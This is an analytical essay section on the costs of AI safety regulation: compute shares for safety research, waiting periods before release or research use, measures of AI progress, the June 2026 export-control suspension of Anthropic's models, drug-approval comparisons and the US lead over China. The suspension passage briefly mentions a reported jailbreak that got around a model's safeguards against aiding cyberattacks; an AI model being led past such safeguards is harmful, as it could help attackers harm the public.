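Restrictions can still drive customers away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's "data retention issues" among the possible reasons Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses often want a supplier to keep none of their data, but an AI company may need to keep some to detect misuse. If Anthropic kept the data as a safeguard, any sales it lost as a result are part of the safety tax. But Mowshowitz also mentions unpopular models and stronger competition, and revenue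 still grew 45% in three months, so any effect of data retention is hard to isolate.

### How many chips go to safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded because the amount would not grow as OpenAI acquired more computing power. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, the promised share would fall from 20% to 2.5% in three years.

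OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even that promise. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. A law requiring that share would therefore have added to OpenAI's costs.

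In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it spent on AI research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development used 70% of all its computing power, safety work would cost about $235 million a quarter at second-quarter prices. That is hundreds of times the highest estimate of a developer's first-year paperwork costs under New York's law, although Anthropic chose to do this work.

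A single week may not be typical, because a large training run would temporarily lower the safety share. Anthropic also cautioned, as IT之家 noted, that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the share understates the effort if people using few chips do much of the work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to change if developers agreed to slow down together.

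Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. According to Gan, it describes the company's chips as "a single, fungible pool" that Anthropic can move between research, training, customers and internal use, and says that demand has historically exceeded what the company could supply. Forlini reports that Anthropic bought most of its computing power years ahead and has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion.

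Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence than a lobbying letter because investors can sue if it is misleading, but it is still written to reassure them. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

### Taking the chips from customers or from research

A rule that made developers use a larger share of their computing power for safety research would leave less for other uses, mainly capability research and serving customers. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to compare taking it from each. The model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. With those shares, the modeled developer takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts at everything.

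In the model, the pace of progress is

*φ* × (*x* × *K*)^½.

Here *x* is the share of chips in capability research, *K* is the total stock of chips, and *φ* measures how much the developer's current AI speeds up research. The formula doesn't include the shares for customers and safety. If the developer moves chips from customers to safety, customers get less service, but *x* stays at 50% and every milestone arrives on its original date.

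Taking chips from capability research delays progress, but less than proportionally. Halving *x* cuts the pace to about 71% of what it would otherwise be at the same stage, because the last experiments a developer adds are worth less than the first. The stock of chips in the model also doubles every six months, so a developer that halves *x* has more chips when it reaches the later stages, and it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. For smaller changes, each percentage point of computing power taken from research delays the finish by about 0.11 months, or a little over three days.

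Taking the same percentage point of computing power from paying customers looks more expensive. Anthropic's customers provide all of its $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue but use at most 27% of its computing budget. If that revenue were spread evenly across the computing power they use, moving one point of the total away from them would cost at least $430 million a quarter. The real loss would be smaller, because a developer would cut its least valuable services first and could raise prices for the rest.

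Gan treats the total number of chips as fixed in advance, which is the weakest part of the claim that customer funding leaves capability dates unchanged. Revenue helps pay for chips, so a developer that turned customers away for long enough would buy fewer of them, and its research would slow too. Gan replies that developers commit to buying computing power years ahead, so the slowdown would come after the 18-month period. Anthropic's commitments support this, but the company still has to pay its bills, and investors may lend less to a company that is losing customers.

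Whether customers lose less when chips are taken from research or from customer service depends on what happens once the research is finished. If the freed chips can serve customers right away, delaying the research makes customers wait longer for them, so it harms customers less to take chips from customer service now. If the freed chips are badly suited to serving customers, research should also give some up. A developer that devotes a larger share of its chips to research loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. In the model, once research uses more than 64% of the chips, taking them from research harms customers less in every case.

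Anthropic may already be past that point, because at least 62% of its computing costs in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses other than serving paying customers. But those uses include free users and internal work, so the share spent on research could be below 64%. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

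In the model, raising safety research from 5% to about 15% of chips, with all the extra chips taken from serving customers, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early in the period lowers it to 51%. The 75% is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, so these figures can't show how much a real rule would reduce risk. The cost results are more useful, because they suggest that a rule could triple safety research without delaying the frontier, at least for a while, if the developer were willing to lose sales. Such a rule would protect a country's lead in capability but give foreign competitors a chance to win customers.

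### Telling safety research from capability research

All of this assumes that the two kinds of research can be told apart. Human-feedback training made GPT-3 both safer and a far better product, so OpenAI could have counted that training as either kind. Sun and colleagues trained their models on safety and mathematics in the same run, so measuring chip use would not show how much computing power went to each.

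In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest counting any work that improves a model's capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes the model safer. They admit that capability research is hard to define crisply. They think extra auditing could limit the error in a developer's reported figures to about 6%, even if the developer tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing power, the error could be larger than everything Anthropic spends on safety research. Total computing power is easier to check. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

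The overlap between safety and capability research affects the burden a rule imposes as well as its enforcement. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work and asked what a regulator would most want to know before fixing the shares. When freed chips could serve customers, the answer was whether safety research also advances capability. If it does, moving chips to safety delays the frontier less and customers lose less, so the regulator can require more safety research.

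A developer can use the same ambiguity to meet a safety rule or to argue against one. If a rule required 20% of its chips to go to safety, it could relabel product research as safety work and meet the target while diverting almost no computing power from its products. When arguing against a new rule, it could count the same research as part of its safety tax, although it would have done it anyway.

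## The cost of waiting: delayed training and release

Delay is the strongest part of the firms' case. A developer can pay for paperwork out of revenue and make up for a slow safeguard with more chips, but it can't easily recover two months in which a competitor kept working. Engineers made filters and pollution equipment cheaper by improving them, but such improvements don't shorten a fixed waiting period.

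Delay also costs far more than paperwork. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If a new model would have raised sales by a tenth, holding it back for 60 days would cost about $1.1 billion in revenue. That is roughly 2,000 times the chatbots' highest estimate of what a developer's first-year paperwork would cost under New York's law.

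A company may later recover some of the revenue it loses to a delay, and delaying sales doesn't necessarily delay research. The loss depends on whether the rule delays training or release.

### What stops and what carries on

A late release mainly postpones sales. The developer can already use the finished model internally to write code and run experiments, and it can give its researchers the chips that would have served customers. Progress inside the company need not slow unless the lost revenue eventually limits how many chips it can buy.

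A late start to training delays the model itself, as in Anthropic's six-week delay. But researchers can use the idle chips for smaller experiments in the meantime, and a training run that starts six weeks later can use what they learn. The resulting model is probably a little better than the one originally planned, so the developer loses less than six weeks of progress.

A limit on using a model for research, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, does not affect sales but slows work on the next model. This kind of delay has the most direct effect on who leads, because developers expect AI to do much of their future research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of its business plan, and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

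| What the rule delays | Sales of the new model | Research inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Stop | Continues, with the new model |
| Start of training | Start later | Continues, without the new model |
| Research use | Continue | Continues, with older models |

If every model has to wait 60 days for release, customers get each one 60 days late, but the gap doesn't grow, because work on the next model continues during the wait. Delays from limits on research use, however, can accumulate. Suppose each wait to use a model for research delays the next model by 20 days. That model then starts helping to develop its own successor 20 days late, and another wait adds 20 more. After five generations, the developer is 100 days behind where it would have been without the limits.

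### Sixty to ninety days as a share of the lead

To convert days into capability, one needs a measure of how fast AI improves. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If all progress stopped for *d* days, the developer would lose

14 × *d* ÷ 365 points.

A 60-day wait would therefore cost 2.3 points and a 90-day wait 3.5.

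Comparing the delay with the American lead is simpler, because both are lengths of time. The table uses David Sacks's figure of six to nine months for the lead.

| Wait | Share of a six-month lead | Share of a nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 33% | 22% |
| 90 days | 49% | 33% |

A single rule that used up half of the lead would justify serious alarm, and two such delays a year would use up all of it. But the percentages assume that only one side waits and that it makes no progress while waiting, and none of the three kinds of delay stops all progress. The table shows how much of the lead would be lost to a complete halt in AI research, which is much stricter than Amodei's proposal.

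### If AI speeds up AI research

The figure of fourteen points a year may also be out of date. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

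Applying these multipliers to 14 points a year shows how much the cost of a complete halt could vary.

| Pace of progress | Lost in 60 days | Lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 1.4 times as fast | 3.2 points | 4.8 points |
| 1.9 times as fast | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 2.8 times as fast | 6.4 points | 9.7 points |

The conversion is rough because Anthropic's version of the index is not identical to Epoch's. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, which would put the loss at 4.8 to 7.2 points.

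A faster pace raises the cost in points, but the effect on the lead also depends on how fast the follower moves. Let the leader advance at pace *v* without the rule and at pace *w* during the wait, while the follower advances at pace *f*. Compared with having no rule, the leader's lead at the end of the wait is shorter by

*d* × (*v* − *w*) ÷ *f* days.

If the leader and the follower move at the same pace and the leader stops completely, it loses one day of lead for each day it waits. If the leader was moving twice as fast, a 90-day halt loses it 180 days of lead, measured at the follower's pace. It already had 90 of those days and would have gained the other 90 by continuing.

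Under a limit on research use, *w* is well above zero, because the developer can still use its older models. Estimating *w* requires knowing roughly how much the newest model helps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this by working backward from METR's result. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, so better methods must be arriving about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labor, so AI must be multiplying researchers' work four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

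The same reasoning gives a rough cost for the waiting period. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from computing power and half from better methods, and that the second half has since tripled. The developer now moves at 0.5 + 1.5, or 2 times its old pace. A new model that doubled its researchers' output again would raise that to

0.5 + 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.6.

| What the rule stops for 90 days | *v* | *w* | *f* | Change in today's lead | Shortfall compared with no rule |
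|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, equal pace | 1 | 0 | 1 | −90 days | 90 days |
| Everything, leader twice as fast | 2 | 0 | 1 | −90 days | 180 days |
| Research use, follower also sped up by AI | 2.6 | 2 | 2 | None | 28 days |
| Research use, follower not sped up | 2.6 | 2 | 1 | +90 days | 56 days |

In the last two rows, the waiting period slows the growth of the developer's lead but doesn't reduce the lead it has today. This would probably hold in practice for a single wait, because a developer with a lead of six to nine months can use its previous model, which is likely to be about as good as the follower's best. The rule would shrink the lead only if the follower did research faster with its newest model than the leader did with its second newest.

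The example leaves out compounding, which is the firms' best remaining argument. If each model makes the next one arrive sooner, the lead a developer failed to gain could matter more than the lead it kept. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In that case, a 28-day shortfall might come when it would hurt the developer most. That is also when the developer would least understand what it was building, which is why Amodei wants the wait.

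Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure that progress will compound. A doubling of pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power was already severely limiting research, but it could still do so later. If it does, AI researchers will spend more time waiting for experiments, and taking the newest model away from them will slow their work less.

It also matters whether AI caused the speed-up. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. The public can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic may just have been late to adopt a method OpenAI was already using. OpenAI's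 pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic's pace also doubled once, about a year later.

If that is right, the newest model contributes much less to research than Cotra supposes, and a rule against using it would do a company little harm. A company therefore can't easily argue both that AI is not yet speeding up its research and that a limit on using AI for research would ruin the company.

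### Why pretraining loss gives a very different answer

OpenAI has proposed another measure, pretraining loss. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gave a probability *p* to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, its loss over *N* words is

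−(1 ÷ *N*) × (sum of log *p*).

A model that always predicted the right word with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is loss expressed on a different scale.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI would miss as much progress in a 60-day halt as it used to make in 14 months, and as much in a 90-day halt as it used to make in 21. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how METR fitted the trend. With that range, a 60- to 90-day halt would mean missing between about eight months and two and a half years of progress at the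 earlier pace.

There are good reasons not to cite the 21 months as an argument against waiting periods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, set out several in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but points out that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He also warns that a limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning.

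Two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. At 14 points a year, that 22-point difference is about 19 months of progress, and a chart of pretraining loss would show almost none of it.

This also helps explain the sevenfold jump. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI had made most of its gains in later stages of training, so its pretraining loss had improved slowly, and any faster improvement would look dramatic by comparison. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss kept falling through the same years and that its curve bends less clearly in 2026.

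Part of the jump may also be a one-time event. The forum commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of accumulated human research in a single model around March 2026 and followed it with larger training runs. Gw calls this the hypothesis to beat but doesn't claim to have proved it. If gw is right, the 0.156 figure describes a company catching up and shouldn't be projected onto a future waiting period. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text, and that a change in how its models split up words might have affected the scores.

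METR has since offered a possible explanation for why the capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. Models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a model can score higher by reasoning for longer even when its basic predictions barely improve.

The capabilities index has weaknesses too. Epoch AI dates the last clear acceleration in its best score to April 2024, long before AI did much AI research. In a separate comparison of measures, it found no acceleration in a programming test that limits models to five attempts and no outside tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Still, the index covers everything that makes a model useful, including reinforcement learning, so it is the better basis for estimating how much a delay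 hurts competitiveness.

The limits Pachocki proposes would cause a delay, because a developer that reached one would have to stop improving its pretraining. As Lorica reports, Anthropic has pointed out that such a developer could use the time to find better training methods. It could then recover part of the lost ground as soon as the limit rose. This reduces the competitive harm to the developer, but it also means the rule slows capability gains by less than its supporters intend.

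### The suspension of June 2026

The US government has taken frontier models off the market in one case. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026, and offered Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, more selectively. Three days later, an export-control order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

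The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available. The order therefore combined two kinds of delay, since it stopped sales and kept some of the company's researchers from using its best models.

The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The company had reviewed a demonstration that used the technique to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it wrote that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. These claims come from a company defending its product, and the government has not published its evidence.

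Foreign users lost access without warning. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that "a foreign government" had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it (CXM, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they could check their users' nationality.

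On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to a small group of vetted partners (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30 after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days.

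Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost. At its second-quarter average of about $127 million a day, the company's total revenue over 18 days would be $2.3 billion. If the two models would have brought in a tenth of that, the loss was at most $230 million, and less if some customers used Anthropic's older models instead. The tenth is only an illustration, but a model on sale for three days is unlikely to have earned most of the company's income.

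Revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz doesn't give the suspension as a reason. This is only weak evidence that the suspension did no lasting harm, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without it.

There is even less evidence on foreign rivals. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, cites critics who thought the restrictions came just as China was catching up, and notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had reportedly matched leading American models on some cybersecurity tests. The head of Lindy, an AI start-up, had moved all of its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Coinbase and Shopify were also using Chinese models. Kitson attributes each of these choices to cost. Chinese models would have been cheaper even without the suspension, so these examples don't show that it drove customers away.

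At the older pace of progress, an 18-day halt to all progress would have set Anthropic back about 0.7 points on the capabilities index. The actual setback must be smaller, because most of its American staff could keep working with the models and everyone could use the older ones.

The order would be more expensive per day than a waiting period that a company could plan for, so the episode is a poor test of a safety law. Anthropic had only a few hours to prepare, did not know what it had to fix, and had to withdraw a product that customers had already started to use. The European banks that had eight months to raise their capital likewise did more damage to borrowers than banks that had years.

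For other reasons too, a general rule would probably cost firms more than the order did. The order was too short for most businesses to change suppliers, and it came before many depended on Fable. Because of its own delay, OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, gained less than it might have. A 90-day hold on every new release would give customers more time to leave.

The order may have done harm that doesn't appear in quarterly revenue. A foreign hospital or bank now knows that the US government can switch off an American model overnight, so it might choose a model it can run on its own computers. A published rule with fixed dates would worry such customers much less. In that respect, the episode supports predictable rules over improvised ones, but it provides little evidence about whether firms can afford rules.

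### How long developers already wait

The incremental cost of a waiting period depends on how long developers would have waited anyway, and their practice has varied enormously.

| Model or policy | What the developer held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | About nine months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4, 2022–2023 | Release after training | More than six months |
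| OpenAI's open-weight models, 2025 | Release, for extra safety tests | About three weeks |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2026 | Research use of a new model | 14 days |

OpenAI released GPT-4 six months after training it, so a 60-day hold after training would not have delayed it further. OpenAI used those months to improve the model as well as test it, so not all of that time counts as safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving some testers only days to examine a new model, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

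Anthropic says that its own staff, outside firms, and the American and British governments spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Because many testers can work at once, a team of 50 could do 4,000 hours of testing in two weeks. A 60-day rule adds about a month for a developer that already spends four weeks on such tests, and nearly two months for one that spends three days.

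Some checks take longer however many testers there are. METR's assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is near the middle of Amodei's 60- to 90-day range, which suggests his figure isn't arbitrary. But Anthropic kept working during the assessment, so this kind of check doesn't require a halt. Waiting is necessary only if using the model before the results are in would be dangerous.

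Voluntary delays are also the best evidence of how much waiting alone can hurt a company's competitiveness. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and had attracted a huge audience by the time Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic may have lost an early chance to become the best-known company in the field, though it later grew into one of the largest AI companies. A rule that applied to both companies would have prevented most of that loss. This may be why Mowshowitz finds Anthropic unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

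### A comparison with drug approval

Economists have studied delay most closely in medicine, where a company must prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. Within a decade, the typical review time for an ordinary new drug had fallen from about two years to a little over one.

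*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and Eric Sun, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. The delay had therefore harmed patients as well as company profits, and shortening it was worth the added risk.

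This is evidence that waiting can do society serious harm. It applies most directly to AI models that can do something valuable no existing model can, such as finding a treatment. Most users of a delayed AI model, unlike patients waiting for the first drug to treat their disease, can use last month's model or a competitor's. An unsafe drug also harms mainly the people who take it, while a dangerous AI model could harm many people who never used it, so the 56,000 years of life are a poor guide to how much harm waiting might prevent.

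Drug companies have also made large claims about the cost of delay. For years, figures of several million dollars in lost sales per day circulated in the industry. In 2024, researchers at Tufts University put the typical loss at about $500,000 a day. Even that is a private cost to the company, because some of the lost sales go to competing drugs.

Long waits can also change what companies choose to invent. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that companies run fewer trials of treatments for early-stage cancers, which take longer to test. This is partly because a patent keeps running during the trials, leaving less time to sell the drug before it expires. An AI model loses its value faster than a patent does, since a better model usually appears within months. A developer facing a long hold on release might skip a model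 that would be out of date by the time it went on sale.

The comparison with drug approval is more reassuring about foreign competition. A Swiss or Chinese company also needs FDA approval to sell a drug in the United States, so the wait doesn't put American companies at a disadvantage in their home market. A hold on AI releases could work the same way if it applied to every model sold in the country. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a limit on research use, which has no real counterpart in medicine, because an American regulator can't control what a Chinese developer does in its own laboratories.

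Deadlines can make an agency's safety reviews less reliable. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of their data. If they are right, an AI agency with a fixed 60 days to examine each model might also approve some just before the deadline without finishing its tests. Amodei's proposal would reduce that danger by letting the agency lengthen the wait, but this would make it harder for developers to plan.

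## From a firm's cost to a country's lost lead

A 90-day wait could cost an American developer a billion dollars in sales and still leave the United States as far ahead of China as before. Whether the country loses ground depends on what Chinese developers do in those 90 days, whether the rule also applies to them, and whether the American firm responds to the lost sales by cutting research or by accepting lower profits. For the rule to harm the country, losing a few months of its lead would also have to matter.

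### How far ahead the United States is

David Sacks's figure of six to nine months is close to what testers have measured. Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its capabilities index, where an American model has held first place since 2023. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports on an April 2026 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, describes a British government study that compared the cyberattack skills of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Epoch AI has also compared open and closed models on its index. Both comparisons are indirect evidence about China, which makes most of the best open models. The highest recent estimate is in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as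 models may fall behind*.

| Comparison | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British study, open models on cyberattacks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Ahmed, Chinese models, November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

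Other estimates make the gap look much smaller because they compare scores instead of dates. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. Converting these percentages into months depends on how fast the best score is rising. A 3% gap is a month of progress if the best score rises 3% a month, but a year if it rises 3% a year.

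The gap also depends on which skill is tested. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks.

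Faster progress can shorten a follower's lag in months without narrowing the gap in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open models corresponds to eight points on its index. At the older pace of 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would have meant a lag of almost seven months.

### What a delay does to the lead

A rule shortens the lead by the leader's delay minus the rival's delay. The rival's delay can come from two places. A rival that copies the leader has to wait for something to copy, so part of the leader's delay passes on to it. New rules at home or a shortage of chips may slow it further. If *L* is the old lead, *d* the leader's delay, *c* the share of that delay that passes on, and *f* any other new delay to the rival, the new lead is

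*L* − *d* + *c* × *d* + *f*.

Suppose the lead is 7.5 months, the middle of Sacks's range, and a rule delays American developers by 2.5 months.

| Rival | Rival's delay | New lead | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, so that half the delay passes on | 1.25 months | 6.25 months | 1.25 months |
| Works independently | None | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| Copies, and loses another month to new rules at home | 2.25 months | 7.25 months | 0.25 months |

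The share that passes on probably grows with time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a foreign follower to his model of how a developer uses its chips. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is

*a* + *δ* × *G*.

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is its distance behind the leader in capability, and *δ* is the share of that distance it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the follower gets closer, has less left to copy, and slows down toward *a*. It catches up after

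(1 ÷ *δ*) × ln(1 + *δ* × *G* ÷ *a*)

months. A follower that was six months behind might therefore need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. Gan took those two numbers from the AI Futures Project and worked backward to the amount of copying they imply, which was 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The 81% is only as good as the two judgments behind it, because nobody has measured copying directly.

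For a 7.5-month lead and the same twelve months to catch up, the formula's initial result is less reassuring than the table. The lead shrinks by about 2.25 months by the end of a complete 2.5-month halt, because the follower still has plenty to copy. Once the leader resumes its old pace, the loss falls to 1.25 months about seven months after the halt ends, and to 0.8 months a year after. The leader would never regain any of the 2.5 months against an independent rival moving at the same pace. It might not recover against a copying rival either if the rule imposed another halt with every new model.

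There is good evidence that Chinese developers copy, but less evidence of how much copying helps them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up. Several developers reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those that publish their models.

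Followers gain more by training on the answers of a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of one model's reasoning skill to smaller models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for having several times less computing power, but not for the whole tenfold gap. A model trained this way may also do well on familiar tests but worse on other tasks.

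Because of distillation, a rule's effect on the American lead depends on which activity it delays. If a rule delays a model's release, foreign developers have to wait to train on its answers, while its maker can already use it for research. The American lead in capability could grow, although the company would lose sales. Amodei's proposed limit on research use could have the opposite effect. Sales would continue during the 60 to 90 days, so a foreign developer might train on the new model's answers or use the model in its own research, while the company that built it could not use it for research. The American company could prevent some of this by choosing its first customers carefully, but it would then lose sales as well.

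### Rules that reach foreign developers

Chinese developers face regulation too, though American opponents of regulation often talk as if they didn't. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese rules on what data developers may train on, what their models may produce, and how they must register and undergo review before offering a service. Much of this is political censorship. For example, one official safety benchmark includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims.

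China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data by hand and show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. At five minutes a sample, the hand check would take about 330 hours, similar to the official estimate for the American reporting rule proposed under President Biden.

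The wait for approval probably hurts Chinese developers more than the paperwork does. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that his company had failed its first review without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. There seems to be no public estimate of what the Chinese rules cost the industry as a whole.

These costs do not cancel out the cost of a new American rule. China's 2023 rules apply to services for the Chinese public and exempt models not offered to it, so a Chinese developer can keep doing research while it waits for approval. The rules were also already in force when testers measured the American lead, so the 7.5 months already include any delay they cause. Only a new or stricter Chinese rule would add to *f*.

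Europe's rules treat American and Chinese sellers more equally. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. But the Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose a systemic risk, and this exemption helps Chinese developers that publish their weights. A European company can also download such a model and run it on its own computers, even if the developer ignores the Act. An EU regulator could much more easily fine OpenAI, which has European offices and customers, than a Chinese developer with neither.

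American state laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53 applies to developers of any nationality, but some Chinese developers may earn too little to trigger its heaviest duties. A rule on sales can bind foreign companies, as drug approval does, but a limit on research can't.

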